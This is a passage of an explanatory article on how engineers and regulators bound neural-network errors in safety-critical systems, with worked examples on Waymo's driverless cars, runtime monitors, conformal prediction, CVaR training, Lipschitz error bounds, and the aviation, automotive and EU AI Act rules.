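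The correction is accurate only if the frequencies used in it are accurate. If drivers actually cut in once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate above is ten times too low. The simulated drivers also have to react like real ones. A simulator tests only the kinds of events that its designers included. If it never shows a police officer disappearing behind a truck, oversampling will not reveal the fault that led to the recall for hand signals.

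Reconstructions of past crashes have a similar gap. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid many human errors. But a collection of human crashes is unlikely to include errors that people rarely make, such as stopping for a school bus and then concluding that the car is in its way.

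### Average benefit against rare severe failures

The case for deployment is that it prevents injuries. If Waymo's comparison is right, human drivers would have injured people in about 840 more crashes over the same miles, 55 of them serious. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that more people would be harmed while companies waited for nearly perfect cars than if they released cars only slightly better than human drivers. On this view, it would be wrong to take the cars off the road for a fault that has not injured anyone, because human drivers would replace them and injure many people.

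Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so when it decided on the recall. The comparison is fair, but even a lower rate for Waymo's cars would not show that their violations are as harmless as those of human drivers. A human driver who passes a bus may slow down on seeing a child, while nobody outside the company knows how reliably the software does. Waymo states that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing the buses.

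The opposing argument is that the average is unreliable if it leaves out the worst events. By Waymo's figures, it prevents about 42 serious crashes a year at 4 million miles a week. A fault that caused 1,000 serious crashes at once would cancel that benefit if it happened about once every 24 years. Five years without such an event would not rule this out, since by the rule of three they would still be compatible with one every 20 months. Nothing in Waymo's record suggests a disaster of this size is likely, and the company could stop its fleet before all the cars failed, but the crash statistics alone can't exclude it. Other evidence would be needed, such as a limit on how many cars receive a new release at once, or tests of how the cars behave when they lose contact with remote staff.

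Most of the practical disagreements are narrower than whether to allow driverless cars at all. Austin's school district asked Waymo to pause service during the hours when children get on and off buses. The pause would have affected few miles, so it would have given up little of the average benefit while removing nearly all the exposure to a known fault until Waymo could repair it. Waymo accepted this kind of restriction for flooded roads and freeways. It has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and its cars have repeatedly entered closed lanes there. Its low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, because the speeds are higher and the errors are different.

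## How engineers and regulators limit the errors that remain

Waymo kept its cars away from conditions in which they had failed by taking them off freeways. Engineers can also intercept a network's errors as they happen, design the network so that some errors are impossible, or estimate how large an error might be. Several of these measures come with a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee depends on an assumption that somebody has to check.

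### Narrowing the operational domain

Removing inputs from the network's domain can lower the worst-case error and never raises it. However, the network can then be used for fewer inputs, and a person or a slower method has to handle those outside the smaller domain.

The difficult part is detecting when the system leaves its domain. The simplest check compares each input with its range in the training data, but is weak when there are many inputs. Suppose that ten inputs each range from 0 to 1, and that the training data fill the largest ball that fits inside this ten-dimensional cube. The ball takes up only 0.25 per cent of the cube, so the check accepts every point in the other 99.75 per cent, where there are no training data.

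Developers also tend to describe a domain in words, such as "daylight without snow", while the network receives pixels, so somebody has to translate one into the other. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that the domain is a key part of a developer's safety argument in European aviation, but that regulators give no guidance on tools and methods for meeting their objectives.

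Some systems cannot stop operating as soon as conditions move outside their domain. If snow begins to fall while a driverless car is crossing a long bridge, the car still has to reach a place where it can stop. The network must therefore work in a somewhat larger domain than the one in which a trip may begin.

### A monitor and a proven fallback

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a neural network's commands while the system is running. If it detects danger, it hands control to a *fallback*, a controller simple enough for engineers to prove safe. Safety then depends on the monitor and the fallback, so developers can make the network as complex as they like.

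The monitor can check whether the fallback could still prevent an accident, although the monitor usually has no correct answer to compare with the network's. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres. If the monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle twice a second, the car can cover another 10 metres between measurements. The monitor therefore applies the brakes whenever the distance is below 50 metres (a little more if the network could make the car accelerate between measurements). The car then stops before any stationary obstacle, whatever the network does, provided that the brakes work and the measured distance is correct. If a second neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the guarantee depends on that network's accuracy.

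A monitor that misses some errors can still help a lot. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the errors, the rate of uncaught errors per hour is

$$10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=10^{-7}.$$

That is the rate the FAA tolerates for "hazardous" failure conditions. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the network's errors occur because ice covers a sensor, and that the monitor uses the same sensor and misses all of these errors. The rate becomes

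$$10^{-4}\times(0.01\times1+0.99\times0.001)\approx1.1\times10^{-6},$$

which is eleven times too high. Even a monitor that caught every other error would only lower the rate to $10^{-6}$. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help far more.

It is also hard to show that a monitor misses only one error in 1,000. By the rule of three, engineers would have to see it catch about 3,000 network errors without a miss. At one error per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The monitor reduces testing time only if engineers can prove that it works or can provoke the network's errors artificially. Provoked errors may have different causes from natural ones, so such a test could easily leave out a cause such as ice.

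Monitors also raise false alarms. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, about ten in eleven handovers are unnecessary. The fallback therefore also has to be safe when the network has made no error, which rules out sudden braking in fast traffic.

The fallback can be a person. In a paper for aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People need training, timely alerts and a workable way to override the system, and they may trust it too much or too little. One such fallback was the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off.

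### Errors that the design makes impossible

Engineers can build a known law or limit into a network so that its output obeys the law whatever the weights are. Take the city with a cheap generator behind a 100 MW line and an expensive generator nearby, and suppose the expensive one can also produce up to 100 MW. If demand is 150 MW, the cheap generator has to produce between 50 and 100 MW. The designer can let the network output only a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and calculate

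$$g_{\text{cheap}}=50+50s,\qquad g_{\text{expensive}}=150-g_{\text{cheap}}.$$

For other levels of demand $D$, the cheap generator's range runs from $\max(0,D-100)$ to $\min(100,D)$. Supply always equals demand and nothing exceeds its limit, even if the network is untrained. The best value here is $s=1$. If the network outputs 0 instead, the city pays for 50 MW of expensive power it did not need, but no line overloads.

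Real power grids have thousands of limits and nonlinear equations, so the permitted outputs rarely form a simple range. The control software can move the network's output to the nearest permitted point. Finding that point may require a conventional solver, which uses up some of the time the network was meant to save.

Some constraints take almost no effort to impose. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, its output can never fall when an input rises, because $\max(0,z)$ never falls when $z$ rises. An engineer could use such a network to predict a car's stopping distance from its speed and load.

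Penalizing violations of a physical law during training is a weaker measure than building the law into the network. For example, a physics-informed network is not guaranteed to satisfy its equation between the points sampled in training. Even a built-in law rules out only physically impossible answers, so a weather forecast can conserve energy exactly and still put the storm in the wrong place.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

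*Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to any network's output. Suppose engineers run a surrogate for line flows on 99 cases they did not use in training and sort its errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 4 MW, they attach a margin of ±4 MW to every later prediction, so a prediction of 80 MW becomes 76 to 84 MW.

If the next case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, which puts it within the margin. With $n$ cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. This proof requires no assumptions about the network or the target, so it also covers a poor network, although the margin will be wide.

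However, the 95 per cent is an average over inputs. Suppose that 5 per cent of days are stormy, and that the margin contains the true flow on 99 per cent of calm days but only 19 per cent of stormy ones. Then

$$0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.19=0.95,$$

so the guarantee holds exactly, although the margin is too small on four stormy days out of five. A grid operator needs it most on those days.

Engineers can calculate a separate margin for stormy days if they have data from enough of them. A 95 per cent margin requires at least 19 stormy days, and a miss rate of $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha-1$. A miss rate of one in a billion would require almost a billion stormy days. A 95 per cent margin is low for a controller that makes one prediction a second, because its errors would exceed the margin about 180 times an hour.

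Dividing the inputs ever more finely does not lead to a guarantee for each input. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that if inputs vary continuously, any method that promises 95 per cent coverage at every input, without assumptions about the data, must give intervals that are infinitely long on average. The exact input has almost certainly never occurred before, so the data cannot rule out any value there. An assumption such as a limit on the target's slope makes finite intervals possible, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee under distribution shift, because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

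### Training for the worst cases

Developers can change what training minimises. GroupDRO, which minimises the average loss in the worst group, needs somebody to define the groups. An alternative that needs no groups is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst losses only. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, gives a definition that, for a loss $Z$ with a known distribution, comes to

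$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Z)=\min_\beta\Big\{\beta+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,Z-\beta)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\beta$ is the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and the formula then gives the average of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of losses. This average covers all losses when $\varepsilon=1$ and approaches the worst-case loss as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

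The earlier weather example shows the drawback. The temperature reaches 30 °C on nine days out of ten and 40 °C on the tenth, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the days. The table gives the forecast that minimises the CVaR of the squared error, with root mean square errors in degrees.

| Losses included | Forecast | RMSE on all days | RMSE on 40 °C days |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 31 °C | 3.0 | 9.0 |
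| worst half | 32 °C | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| worst fifth or fewer | 35 °C | 5.0 | 5.0 |

GroupDRO also forecasts 35 °C if its groups are the two kinds of day. The error on hot days falls by four degrees, but the overall error rises by two thirds. A measurement that helped to predict the hot days would reduce both errors.

Large networks can often fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so GroupDRO changes little by putting more weight on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that GroupDRO helped on new data only with a stronger penalty on large network weights or an early end to training. With those changes, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in their experiments, and average accuracy remained high.

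Tail training has little effect on very rare failures. If a network has a loss of 1 on a millionth of its inputs and 0 on the rest, the average over the worst 1 per cent of losses is only 0.0001. To give the failure full weight, developers would have to set $\varepsilon$ to one millionth and learn from one example in a million. They also have to train for the right kinds of difficulty. *Science of Safe AI* criticises robust training for its narrow and artificial threats. Such training usually prepares image networks for small changes to pixels, but in practice errors come from rain, fog or somebody altering the scene.

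Kishida uses CVaR to verify networks that are already trained. The method considers every distribution of inputs with a given mean and covariance, and bounds the CVaR under the worst of them. This avoids assuming a bell curve, under which extreme values are very rare, but it can be very cautious. For a single quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst 1 per cent of values average 2.7 under a bell curve and about 10 under the worst distribution. For the worst millionth, the averages are 5 and 1,000. The result also depends on the mean and covariance, which can change when the system moves to a new place.

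### Bounds that grow with distance from the data

Conformal prediction, as described above, gives the same margin near the training data and far from it. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, calculate a bound for each input that grows with the distance to the nearest training example. They start from the Lipschitz argument in the first section and apply it to one input at a time. If $\tau$ is the nearest training input, $K$ is a Lipschitz constant for both the target and the network, and the two differ by at most $e$ at $\tau$, then

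$$|f(x)-\phi(x)|\;\le\;2K\,\|x-\tau\|+e.$$

With $K=2$ and $e=0.05$, the bound is 0.45 at a distance of 0.1 and 4.05 at a distance of 1. A monitor can calculate the bound during operation and switch to the fallback when it exceeds a safe limit. The verifiers for power grids could check the network against known formulas, but this bound also works for a target that engineers know only from samples.

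Ataei and colleagues tighten the bound with splines, curves made of polynomial pieces that join at chosen points called knots. If the knots are 0.1 apart and the target's slope changes by at most 10 per unit of input, a straight line between the target's values at two neighbouring knots is wrong by at most $\tfrac{10}{2}\times0.05^2=0.0125$ halfway between them. The simple bound gives 0.2 there for $K=2$ and $e=0$. Their network, K-DAREK, passes each input through a small ReLU network, adds up the results and applies splines to the sums. Training limits the steepness of the ReLU networks. K-DAREK's error bound is the splines' error plus the first stage's error multiplied by the splines' Lipschitz constant.

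An earlier version of the method gave error bounds that were too low in up to 8.2 per cent of cases, and K-DAREK eliminated these violations. Ataei and colleagues also used K-DAREK's bounds in a safety filter for an agent that has to avoid other agents whose behaviour it does not know. The average collision rate fell from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent, but the filter did not guarantee that the agent would avoid collisions. Ataei and colleagues state that the filter's safety condition depends on the error bound and the Lipschitz constant being correct.

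Data can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant is too small, but cannot show that it is large enough. Two samples show that the target function is at least as steep as the line between them, but it may be much steeper somewhere between the samples. The constant therefore has to come from knowledge of the system, such as how fast a power line can heat up at a given current. If the target jumps, as it does for a protective relay, no finite constant is large enough.

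Distance to the nearest training point is also a poor guide when there are many input variables. With a million training points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, the nearest one is typically about 0.23 away, and the simple bound is almost half of $K$. With a thousand points, the distance is about 0.46, so a thousand times as much data only halves the bound. This is roughly what the sampling theorems would lead one to expect.

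### What aviation rules ask for

EASA has written the most detailed guidance on neural networks in aircraft. The guidance sorts AI systems by role. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. According to Christensen and colleagues, the objectives require developers to give measurable bounds on generalisation, verify the network against written requirements, and provide evidence that it behaves stably throughout its domain, including in edge cases (rare in one respect) and corner cases (rare in several respects at once).

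A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse the network's average error can be in use than on the developers' data, so it does not limit the error on a rare input. EASA accepts that the bounds from statistical learning theory are also usually too loose to be useful for large networks. By the rough estimate given earlier, a class of networks with a pseudo-dimension of a million would need about 100 million examples to guarantee a mean squared error of 0.1.

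EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. According to Christensen and colleagues, the draft splits the objective on generalisation into a part that developers meet in advance and a part they meet by testing the trained network. Theory is still too weak to satisfy the first part for large networks. An exhaustive check, like the one behind a Safety Net, satisfies the second part at every grid point.

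Binding rules are less advanced. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. Those requirements cover accuracy and robustness but set no limit on worst-case error. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task.

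SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning called AS6983. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming, so manufacturers do not yet have to follow it.

### Cars, power grids and the EU AI Act

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It is voluntary and adds to older standards on faults in car electronics and on hazards that arise without any fault. It covers wrong outputs from a network that runs exactly as designed. Manufacturers start from the ways the vehicle could hurt someone, derive requirements for the network and its data, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument includes rare conditions if they could lead to harm. The specification sets no numerical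 limit on average or worst-case error, so manufacturers have to choose and defend the figures themselves.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, but this figure can be an average. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans, and providers must protect them against adversarial inputs where appropriate. The article does not require a bound on the error, so a provider could comply without knowing the worst case.

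These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A network that sets generator outputs could fall into the first group. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response.

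### How critical a task a network may perform

Aviation software has one of five *design assurance levels* (DALs), set by the worst effect of a failure, from A for catastrophic to E for none. Christensen and colleagues report that engineers have made machine learning fit the conventional assurance process only up to DAL C, and only in selected applications such as recognising runway signs. DAL C corresponds to "major" failure conditions, which the FAA tolerates about once in 100,000 flight hours. At levels A and B, the standard verification methods are insufficient. A review that Christensen and colleagues cite found that no single method, including formal verification and runtime monitoring, is enough at every level.

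Wrong advice from a collision-avoidance system can be catastrophic, so the conventional process cannot yet cover a network that gives such advice on its own. Designers can try to keep the network at a low level by assigning the higher one to a monitor and fallback that other engineers develop independently. Whether the lower level is justified then depends on whether a shared cause, like the icy sensor, could make both the network and its backup fail. EASA applies similar reasoning to aviation software tools. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. A surrogate could therefore avoid qualification if an exact calculation checks the solutions it proposes, but not if it replaces that calculation.

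Neural networks already help drive cars on public roads, where an error can kill. US law lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which set no limit on a neural network's error. Federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, as they did with Waymo's recalls.
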